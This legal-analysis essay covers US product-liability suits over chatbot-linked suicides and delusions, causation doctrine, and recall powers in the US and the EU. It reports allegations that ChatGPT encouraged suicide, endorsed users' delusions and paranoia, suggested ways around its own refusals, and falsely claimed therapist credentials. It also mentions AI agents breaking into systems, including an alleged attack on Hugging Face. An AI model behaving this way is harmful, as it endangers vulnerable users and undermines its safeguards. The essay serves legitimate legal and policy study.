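James Gates filed another suit in San Francisco on the same day as Hill and Works. Google, which settled *Garcia* along with Character Technologies, is also being sued over its own chat model, Gemini. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in federal court in California in March 2026, a father alleges that Gemini drew his adult son into a delusion that ended in suicide. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026, but their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), concerns break-ins by AI agents,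 not injuries to users.

### Whether the conversation contributed

California jurors decide whether a defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A defect isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. An injured person's unusual fragility doesn't excuse the defendant from liability.

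Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't by themselves defeat his parents' claim. His parents have to persuade jurors that he would probably not have died without his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI can use his history to argue that he would have died anyway. But the history can also support his parents, since he had lived with those thoughts for years and died within months of confiding in ChatGPT. That timing is only weak evidence, because his condition might have been getting worse for other reasons and led him to use ChatGPT more.

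Mathias Habib's case has fewer competing explanations, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), who say that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. By contrast, the plaintiff with bipolar disorder has to separate the model's effect from what his illness would have done without it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported his claim that the model drove him deeper into delusions he already had. But he survived, as Hill and Works did, and can testify about which replies he believed.

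The pastor's case looks more like ordinary medical litigation. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Doctors can estimate how much earlier treatment would have improved his chances. His chat log and medical records can show whether he was about to see a doctor when the model reassured him.

The chat log is usually the best evidence of what the user and the model wrote. It shows who first raised a dangerous idea, whether the model encouraged it, and whether the user reported acting on a reply. In *Habib*, the family alleges that the model introduced existential ideas unprompted, a claim the log can confirm or refute. Someone harmed by a user may also be able to get that user's log. In the stalking suit, OpenAI had to give the woman's lawyers copies of the man's chats within days, according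 to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

A chat log doesn't show what happened at school or at home, or what the user would have done without the model. The timing of a message can also limit what the log proves. Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time, and the model allegedly replied with an approving farewell. By then he had apparently made up his mind. His parents can argue that earlier conversations shaped his decision, or that a different reply could still have stopped him. The farewell supports the second argument more than the first.

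### What population studies can add

The number of lawsuits shows very little about cause. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, and many would have mentioned their despair to it. A court needs to know whether users die by suicide more often than similar people who don't use a chat model.

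Suppose a study followed people with similar histories of depression and found 10 suicides per 100,000 a year among those who didn't use a chat model and 14 among those who did. If the model caused the difference, it accounts for 4 of every 14 suicides among users, or 29 percent. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, so this study alone would not be enough. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and a morning sickness drug, the Ninth Circuit applied California law and looked for evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

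For chat models, however, that calculation may be misleading, because a model could save some people and harm others. If a model prevented 6 of the 10 deaths that would otherwise have occurred and caused 10 new ones, the study would still find 14 deaths among users, but the model would have caused 10 of them, or 71 percent. Only evidence about the individual can show whether the model probably caused a particular death. A chat log in which the model argues against telling anyone is evidence that it did, while a log full of calm referrals to a crisis line is evidence that it did not.

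Such a study would also be hard to do well. People in distress may use chat models more, which would make the models look dangerous even if they weren't. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to a model at random, as the MIT and OpenAI trial did, but they can't ethically wait for participants to be seriously hurt. They can measure loneliness or dependence, and an expert then has to argue from those results that the model caused the injury.

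### Whether the defective feature made the difference

The plaintiff has to connect the injury to the feature that made the model defective, because a conversation with a safe model might have contributed to the same injury. For example, a depressed man might become more isolated by spending every evening with any chat model, however well designed.

Rerunning saved snapshots of a model is most useful for showing whether an update caused a particular reply. In the invented companion case, replies from the April 10 version endorsed the man's belief about his medication once in 20 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the March version. If he raised the belief once and got a reply endorsing it, there is only about a 2 percent chance that the March version would have produced the same result, so the update very probably caused that reply.

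The result is less clear-cut over a long conversation. If the man raised the belief 200 times and each reply was independent, the March version would have had an 18 percent chance of endorsing it at least once, while the April version would almost certainly have done so. An expert can still blame the update with about 82 percent confidence, but a provider could lower that figure further by showing that he kept asking until he got the answer he wanted.

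Switching off one chatbot feature at a time, such as memory, separates the feature's effect from that of the topic discussed more cleanly than is possible with social media. The distinction between features and content already matters in court. Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that Judge Kuhl let the plaintiffs' experts testify, provided the plaintiffs didn't try to hold the companies liable merely for allowing other people's content to exist.

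Rerunning the conversation on a safer version of the model can't show how the user would have responded, however. If the safer version answers his fortieth message differently, nobody knows what he would have written next, because his later messages in the log respond to the original replies. An expert can have another AI model play the user, but then the result depends on how well that model imitates him. A rerun can show that a defect produced a reply, but the plaintiff needs other evidence that the reply changed what the user did.

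The plaintiff's choice of alternative design also matters. Adam Raine's parents would gain little by proposing more hotline messages, because OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT directed him to seek help 100 times and he apparently didn't. They would have a stronger case for a design that ends conversations or alerts a parent when the software detects danger, because they allege that it flagged 377 messages. They would still have to persuade jurors that one of those steps would probably have saved him.

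Plaintiffs also need evidence about the version of the model that the person was using. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so his family can't rely on tests of GPT-4o to explain his last conversations, even though the coordinated litigation began with that model.

### When nobody knows what better testing would have found

Causation is hardest to prove when the complaint is that the developer tested too little. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of safety tests and its model gives someone dangerous advice. As Ramakrishnan explains, the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless, that the model hurt him, and also that the skipped tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard.

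Gabriel Weil argues that negligence claims will often fail because the injured person must prove what careful testing would have achieved. A model's inner workings are so opaque that nobody can trace a harmful reply back to missing tests. He sees this as another reason to make developers strictly liable, which would remove that requirement.

Testers can find common failures without understanding a model's weights, so opacity is a smaller obstacle for these than for rare failures. If a model endorses a particular delusion once in 20 conversations, 100 suitable tests have a 99 percent chance of revealing it. If it does so once in 500, they have only an 18 percent chance. Weil's argument is therefore strongest for rare failures. Even for common failures, the plaintiff has to show what the developer would have done about the test results, and the best evidence may be how it responded to bad results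 before earlier releases.

Ramakrishnan answers Weil mainly with cases in which courts relaxed this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of Danocrine, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. Her husband's experts linked the disease to the drug, but proving that a normal dose would have spared her was much harder. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that a double dose is careless because it raises the chance of harmful side effects, so when that kind of harm follows, a court may conclude that the overdose caused it. By the same reasoning, a jury could infer that careless testing caused the kind of dangerous reply that testing is meant to catch.

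Other courts have gone further. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the ship's captain didn't turn back for him. The shipowner had to pay full damages, even though nobody could prove that a search would have found him alive. Courts in asbestos litigation also relaxed the rules, because a worker with cancer could rarely show whose fibers had caused it.

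Ramakrishnan notes that juries usually give a single verdict without separate findings on carelessness and causation, so a judge who sees strong evidence of carelessness can let a case with weaker proof of causation go to the jury. He suspects that judges might dismiss more cases for lack of causation under strict liability, where carelessness is officially irrelevant, but he calls this speculative.

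His reply is convincing on whether the carelessness made the difference, but less so on whether the conversation contributed to the harm. The experts in *Zuchowicz* had good reasons for blaming the drug, and only the effect of the extra dose was in doubt. In *Raine*, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death at all. A lenient judge might send that dispute to a jury, but the jury would still need evidence from the log and from Adam's life. *Zuchowicz* applied Connecticut law, so a California judge could find it persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

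*Haft* is a California decision, but it involved a breach of a safety statute. California's SB 243, which requires a protocol for suicidal users, took effect in January 2026, after Adam's death. A family suing over a later death might use the statute to invoke *Haft* if the court considers ChatGPT a companion chatbot and finds that OpenAI violated the protocol requirement.

### Whether the user's own act breaks the link

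Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a careless defendant responsible for someone's suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant's carelessness is not the legal cause of a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled it, but can be if it produced an uncontrollable impulse. The court allowed broader liability for defendants who intended to cause serious distress.

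OpenAI could use this rule against families whose relatives planned their deaths. Mathias Habib, for example, allegedly asked ChatGPT to help schedule posts to appear after his death. His family would respond that he was not choosing freely, because he was 15 and the model had persuaded him that death was freedom. Plaintiffs can also argue that crisis safeguards exist to prevent suicide. If a suicide always excused the provider, no provider could ever be liable for leaving those safeguards out.

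OpenAI may also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counseled a suicidal man had no duty to prevent his death. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped their son to end his life, not merely that it failed to save him. Four of the suits filed in November 2025 rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Plaintiffs could naturally use that law to answer the argument that the user chose to die. However, because the law requires a deliberate act, they have to attribute intent to the company or its staff, even though only a model wrote the messages.

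The terms of use are a weaker defense. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI showed that it had foreseen some users would seek help with self-harm when it forbade them to do so. Jurors can still reduce an award if the user was partly at fault, though they judge a minor by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would have done. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get around its refusals, which would make it harder to blame Adam for getting around them.

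### When the user harms someone else

Suzanne Adams's estate faces a different obstacle because her son's crime directly caused her death. According to the Daily Journal, he spent hundreds of hours over several months with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's crime doesn't relieve a negligent defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime was one reason the defendant's conduct was negligent. The estate therefore has to show that violence against others was a foreseeable result of reinforcing a user's paranoia.

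Two California decisions suggest where the limit may lie. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple should have made the app lock while a user was driving. An appeals court considered the link between Apple's design and the crash too remote, even for the strict liability claims.

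The allegations about Soelberg are closer to *Weirum*. In *Modisette*, Apple had said nothing to encourage its user to call while driving, but ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that his suspicions about his mother were justified. A case in which a user asks a neutral question and then uses the answer to commit a crime is closer to *Modisette*. According to Law360, OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State University case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

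If the Adams estate wins, jurors will probably still put much of the blame on Soelberg. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for losses such as grief, but the plaintiff can collect all the financial losses from any defendant found liable. If jurors assigned 70 percent of the fault to Soelberg and 30 percent to OpenAI, the company would owe 30 percent of the damages for grief and similar losses, and could have to pay for all the financial losses.

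## Finding who can order a recall in the United States

Even after a plaintiff wins damages, a provider can keep supplying a chat model unless a court or regulator orders it to stop. Four federal agencies can act against various dangerous products, but none has clear power to recall a general chat model.

### Suing over a recall that never happened

In the hypothetical companion case, users complained on April 14 about the April 10 update, and on April 20 the model endorsed the man's delusion about his medication. In most states, he can't sue the provider for failing to recall the new version in those six days. Section 11 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product after the sale only if the government specifically ordered the recall or the seller began one voluntarily. The injured person must also prove that the seller acted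 unreasonably in recalling the product.

The Restatement's comments defend this limit partly on the grounds that recalls are costly. Manufacturers often redesign products to make them safer, and they would hesitate to do so if every improvement obliged them to recall everything they had sold before. The comments add that agencies can gather better data than courts about what a recall would achieve.

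In *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), the plaintiff argued that Genie should have recalled a lift truck for the same reasons it should never have sold it. Those reasons already support an ordinary design claim, and New York's highest court saw no justification for creating a duty to recall. In *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011), a wrench in the trunk of a Lincoln Town Car punctured the fuel tank in a rear-end crash. The Illinois Supreme Court noted that Illinois imposes a duty to recall only when a statute or regulation requires a recall or the manufacturer has undertaken one. Bexis, who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, has collected similar decisions from more than 30 states.

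Bexis includes California because of *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court held that a maker of children's aspirin was not liable for failing to withdraw it. But the FDA had studied the same danger and decided that warnings were enough until researchers knew more, and no agency has made a comparable decision about a chat model. Under California's standard jury instruction No. 1223, jurors can also find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. The plaintiffs in the coordinated San Francisco cases may therefore have an argument that plaintiffs in New York and Illinois lack.

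The usual reasons for the rule are weaker for a hosted model. In *Ford v. Reese* (2009), a Georgia appeals court emphasized the enormous cost of locating, recalling and replacing mass-marketed products. A provider that can restore an earlier version in about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025, doesn't have to locate anyone. But the concern about other users remains, because a withdrawal affects millions of people the jury in an injury case never hears from.

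The man may not need a recall claim. Section 11 concerns products that have already left the seller, but this provider kept supplying the April version after the complaints arrived. He can argue that this was careless, which is an ordinary negligence claim. Section 11 matters more for open-weight models. If someone downloaded a model in March and researchers discovered a serious danger in May, the developer would generally have no duty to recall the copies, though in some states it might have to post a warning.

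Suppose a provider announces that it has withdrawn a dangerous version, but an older phone app still connects to that version, and a user who trusted the announcement gets hurt. Under section 11, the provider is liable if a reasonable company would have checked the old app. Some courts don't accept even this claim. In a 2006 case over a Hamilton Beach toaster, a federal judge found no Indiana decision that recognized a separate claim for negligent recall. The exception is also awkward because a company that makes a mistake in a recall may owe more than one that never tries.

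Suing a company for damages because it failed to recall a product is also different from asking a court to order the recall. In 1982 a federal judge in Massachusetts, hearing a case about a contraceptive device, observed that no court had ever ordered a notification and recall campaign under state law. Courts have mostly left agencies to decide whether to order a recall.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

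CPSC enforces the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which covers articles that people use at home, at school or for recreation. The Act excludes cars, drugs and medical devices because other agencies regulate them. Companies usually start recalls themselves. Under section 15(b), a company must tell CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. CPSC staff and the company then normally agree on a remedy. If the company refuses, the Commission can hold a formal hearing and order it to repair or replace the product or refund the price. The Commission can also ask a federal court to act against an imminent hazard.

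It is unclear whether software that runs on a provider's own computers is an "article" under the Act. CPSC's current leadership has also taken a narrow view of the injuries it can address. In late January 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey wrote to the agency about toys with built-in chat models and asked for an answer by January 31. According to Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI?* (2026), the senators worried that such toys could inhibit creativity, disrupt children's understanding of healthy relationships and collect sensitive information even when they seemed to be off. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had already reported that AI toys would discuss sex with children and tell them where to find dangerous items at home, and OpenAI had cut off one AI teddy bear from its service.

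At a toy industry fair on February 16, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman said the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals only with physical injury (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He said the agency was neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate psychological harm, or physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation." He said extending its authority further would risk exceeding the limits set by Congress. He added that CPSC's data showed no real-world injuries to children from AI in toys, and reminded manufacturers to report any they learned of.

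Under this policy, CPSC would clearly handle a talking bear whose battery overheats, but not one that makes a child lonely. The policy is less clear if the bear tells a four-year-old where her parents keep the matches and she burns herself. Her injury is physical, and talking is arguably how the toy operates. But Feldman said that CPSC is "not a content regulator," so he might attribute the burn to the bear's words and leave it to others. A suicide after months of conversation with a general chat model would fit his description even less.

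Feldman's speech states a policy that a later chairman could abandon, and it doesn't bind a court. The agency might still struggle to force a large provider to act. According to an overview on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, CPSC requested $135 million and 459 staff for the 2026 fiscal year, compared with about 545 employees in 2024. President Trump removed three of its commissioners in May 2025, and another resigned in August, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner. Before the resignation, the two had voted to delegate nearly all the Commission's powers to the chairman. No court had ruled on the delegation when the overview appeared, so a company facing a compulsory recall could challenge the order by arguing that the delegation was invalid.

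### The vehicle regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which covers vehicles and their equipment. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, hold a public meeting and order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court.

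A software fault can require a recall, just as a broken part can. The Act's definition of "defect" includes a defect in a vehicle's "performance," and NHTSA said in 2016 that it treats software as vehicle equipment. The manufacturer can provide the remedy through an over-the-air update, as Tesla did in its 2023 recall of about two million cars over their driver-assistance system. This still counts as a recall, even though owners don't have to take their cars anywhere.

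NHTSA's test for a defect suits chat models unusually well. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering cause. The number only has to be more than trivial, and foreseeable misuse by owners counts as normal use. If a voice assistant misunderstood requests and switched off the headlights in several hundred cars, NHTSA could act without knowing which model weights were responsible.

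However, the danger must concern the vehicle's safety. An assistant that distracts drivers with long arguments might qualify, but one that gives a driver bad advice about chest pain probably would not, because the car is as safe as before. A general chat model on the driver's phone is not part of the car. When a carmaker builds another company's chat model into its vehicles, the carmaker is responsible for the recall, so NHTSA would normally deal with the carmaker and not the model's provider.

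### The Food and Drug Administration

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges that intention mainly by the company's labels, advertisements and other statements. So a chat model is probably a medical device if a company advertises it as a treatment for depression, but probably not if another company offers the same weights as a general assistant, even if thousands of people tell it about their depression.

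How a company describes its product can therefore determine whether the FDA has authority over it. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. An app marketed to help users "feel calmer" may fit that exclusion, while one marketed to reduce panic attacks in people with panic disorder probably doesn't. The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer if the rest of the marketing contradicts it. A companion app is harder to classify when one of its characters claims to be a licensed therapist, as a Character.AI character allegedly did. The FDA would have to decide whether the company intended medical use or merely allowed users to create such characters.

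Device recalls usually start with the company, which must tell the FDA about any correction or removal it makes to reduce a health risk. But if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to immediately stop distributing it and to tell health professionals to stop using it. The FDA can then extend the order to a recall after giving the company a chance to be heard. For a hosted therapy app, the first order might achieve most of what a recall would.

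### The Federal Trade Commission and model deletion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban covers almost any commercial chat model, so the FTC has the broadest reach of the four agencies. It opens an investigation itself, then negotiates a settlement, holds an administrative hearing or goes to court. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles the risk-utility test for a design defect. The Act doesn't mention recalls, so the FTC would have to obtain something similar as a remedy for unfairness or deception.

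The FTC can order a company to delete a model. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms built from it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the orders that followed. Everalbum had to delete face recognition models built from users' photos, and the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to delete models built from children's data. Ring, a camera maker, and Edmodo, an education company, received similar orders in 2023. That year the FTC also alleged that Amazon had unlawfully kept children's voice recordings, but it didn't require the company to delete existing models. It only barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models in the future.

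The logic is that a company shouldn't be able to delete illegally collected data but keep profiting from the model trained on it. Deleting the model also prevents further harm if the model can reproduce private information or draw conclusions from it. But most of these cases concerned how a company got its data, not whether its model hurt anyone. The closest example to a recall of a dangerous model may be the FTC's order against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose biased face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as criminals. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos and every model derived from them.

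Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that deletion can be far out of proportion to the violation. The orders typically cover models built "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. For example, a provider might spend $200 million training a model on 10 million conversations, 500 of which came from young children whose parents never consented. Under that wording, it would have to destroy the whole model even if leaving those conversations out would have made no measurable difference. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause to everyone affected, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

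The legal basis is also untested. No statute specifically authorizes the FTC to order model deletion, and Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on it. The agency has relied on its general power to order relief that fits the violation, and the companies in these cases had not challenged that power. A provider would have much more reason to challenge it if its main product were at stake. It could cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a provision allowing injunctions does not also let the agency recover money.

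A model trained entirely on lawful data could still endorse delusions, and a remedy that deletes models for using unlawful data wouldn't address that. The FTC would have to prove that the provider misled users about safety or supplied the model unfairly. Its current leadership may be reluctant to try. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. The FTC may therefore have authority over a general chat model but never attempt anything like a recall.

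### What the states want OpenAI to change

State attorneys general can ask courts for orders under their states' consumer protection laws. They generally don't have to prove that a chat model caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest part of the private lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts.

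The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. They also found some differences, including a claim under Montana's privacy law and a separate count in Iowa's suit over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates and strengthen its protections for users. Some demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

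Such orders would be closer to a patch than a recall, since OpenAI could keep offering ChatGPT in a changed form. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for particular age groups. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it also said it wanted industry-wide policies, not ones for a single company. The article notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that far fewer attorneys general joined than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

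OpenAI's point about consistency has some merit because, with Florida's suit, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims at once, and each could order a different change to the same service. OpenAI could respond by making different versions for different states or by applying the strictest order everywhere. A joint settlement would avoid conflicting orders, and Meta settled with states over social media in August 2026.

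If a court accepted Florida's June claims about missing warnings and misleading marketing, it could most naturally order better warnings and more accurate advertising, neither of which requires a new model. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's suit, filed on November 16, alleges that inadequate safeguards foreseeably led to a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An order aimed at that problem would change how OpenAI tests and contains its agents, and might not affect ChatGPT's conversations.

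Private plaintiffs can ask for similar changes. Besides damages, Adam Raine's parents want an order requiring age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and regular independent audits. A judge would probably find it easier to order age checks or better advertising than to forbid particular replies. The provider would have a stronger First Amendment defense against a ban on replies, because American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prohibit speech in advance.

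### An order that blocked one user

In the suits against OpenAI over harm to people, the most restrictive order so far applied to only one person's account. A woman alleged that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to generate false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, 2026, and she sued the next day because she feared he would regain access. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6.

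According to Bloomberg, the complaint alleged that OpenAI's automated system flagged and deactivated the account in August 2025, but that an employee reviewed it the next day and restored it. The man later faced four felony charges, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. His former girlfriend could therefore point to a specific person, an immediate danger and a step OpenAI had already taken.

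Those facts made the order relatively easy to grant. The order left ChatGPT unchanged for everyone else, and the judge didn't have to find the model defective. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that preserves the situation until the court can hear more evidence. The order offers limited protection, because a determined user may open another account or switch to another company's model. If hundreds of users posed the same danger, blocking them one at a time would be a poor substitute for fixing the model.

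### Bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government the power that existing agencies lack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

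Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. The government could often avoid a recall, since a dangerous model would never reach the public if the tests revealed the problem. Providers would still need a process for handling problems discovered after approval, as drug makers do.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The emergency power would begin almost at once,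 but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills and think the delay is its biggest problem.

The July 2026 revision of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it gives the clearest picture of how an emergency order might work. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

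That power would rarely help the people in the chatbot lawsuits. *The Frontier Act* (Trahan's office, 2026), the text of the July bill, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. A companion model that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would not meet that definition. A frontier law might not cover a small company's app at all if the app ran on an older or less capable model.

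None of these bills is law. Targeted News Service, which distributes press releases, reported that Schiff announced his bill on December 3 and that Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19, promising the full text later. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, though it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Like the AI LEAD Act, these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 2027. The same deadline applies to a bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

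The federal government already has some influence over model releases through other laws. An executive order of June 2, 2026, specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licensing for new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. Export controls protect national security by restricting who can obtain a technology, so they offer little help to an American user whose therapy app has started encouraging delusions.

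### Matching the product to the authority

The table shows who could act under current law if a company refused to fix a dangerous chat model voluntarily.

| Product | Who has power | What they could obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | The FTC and state attorneys general; no agency has an express recall power | A settlement or order that changes the service or its advertising | They must prove an unfair or deceptive practice |
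| Talking toy | CPSC; the FTC for misuse of children's data | A repair, replacement or refund; deletion of data and possibly of models | CPSC may decline if the harm comes only from the toy's words |
| Car assistant | NHTSA | A free repair, including a software update, or a replacement or refund | The fault must affect vehicle safety |
| Therapy app | The FDA, if the company intends it to diagnose or treat a condition | An immediate stop to distribution, then a recall | An app for general wellness may be exempt, which leaves the FTC and the states |

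## Finding who can order a recall in Europe

The European Union's AI Act expressly provides for recalling AI, which no American statute does. It lets national authorities and the European Commission, the Union's executive, take AI off the market, and it will also require some providers to do so on their own initiative. But most of its safety requirements apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, and an ordinary companion chatbot usually isn't one. The best-known European orders against chat models have instead come from Italy's data protection authority, acting under privacy law.

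### What counts as a recall

*Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A provider that switches off a hosted model has therefore recalled it. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, as it does for other products in European law.

The Act's definition of recall covers only systems made available to "deployers," a term that excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. On a literal reading, disabling a model counts as a recall when a clinic uses it but not when a teenager uses it at home. This gap hardly matters for a hosted model, since authorities can also prohibit its supply. It matters more for a model downloaded to a home computer, because stopping the supply leaves that copy running.

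The Act provides three routes to a recall. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts shown.

| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own duty (Article 20) | The provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
| An order from a national authority (Article 79) | A system endangers people and breaks the Act | At most 15 working days for the company to act | €15 million or 3%; €35 million or 7% for a banned practice | Yes, but the high-risk requirements don't apply yet |
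| A request from the Commission (Article 93) | The Commission considers action against a general-purpose model necessary and appropriate | None stated | €15 million or 3% | Yes |

### The provider's own duty

*Article 20*, the European Commission's official copy of the provision, requires a provider to act once it has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act, even if there has been no injury or order. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, whichever is appropriate, and tell its distributors and business customers. If the system also endangers people, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

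Legislators postponed this duty in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duty now starts on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A high-risk system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A product that never changes could therefore stay exempt for years. A provider that retrains its model every few months will find it harder to keep the exemption, although it could argue that giving the model a warmer tone is not a significant design change.

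### An order from a national authority

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. It must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to state its case first, though the authority can skip this in an emergency.

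If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system violates one of the Act's bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate steps too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

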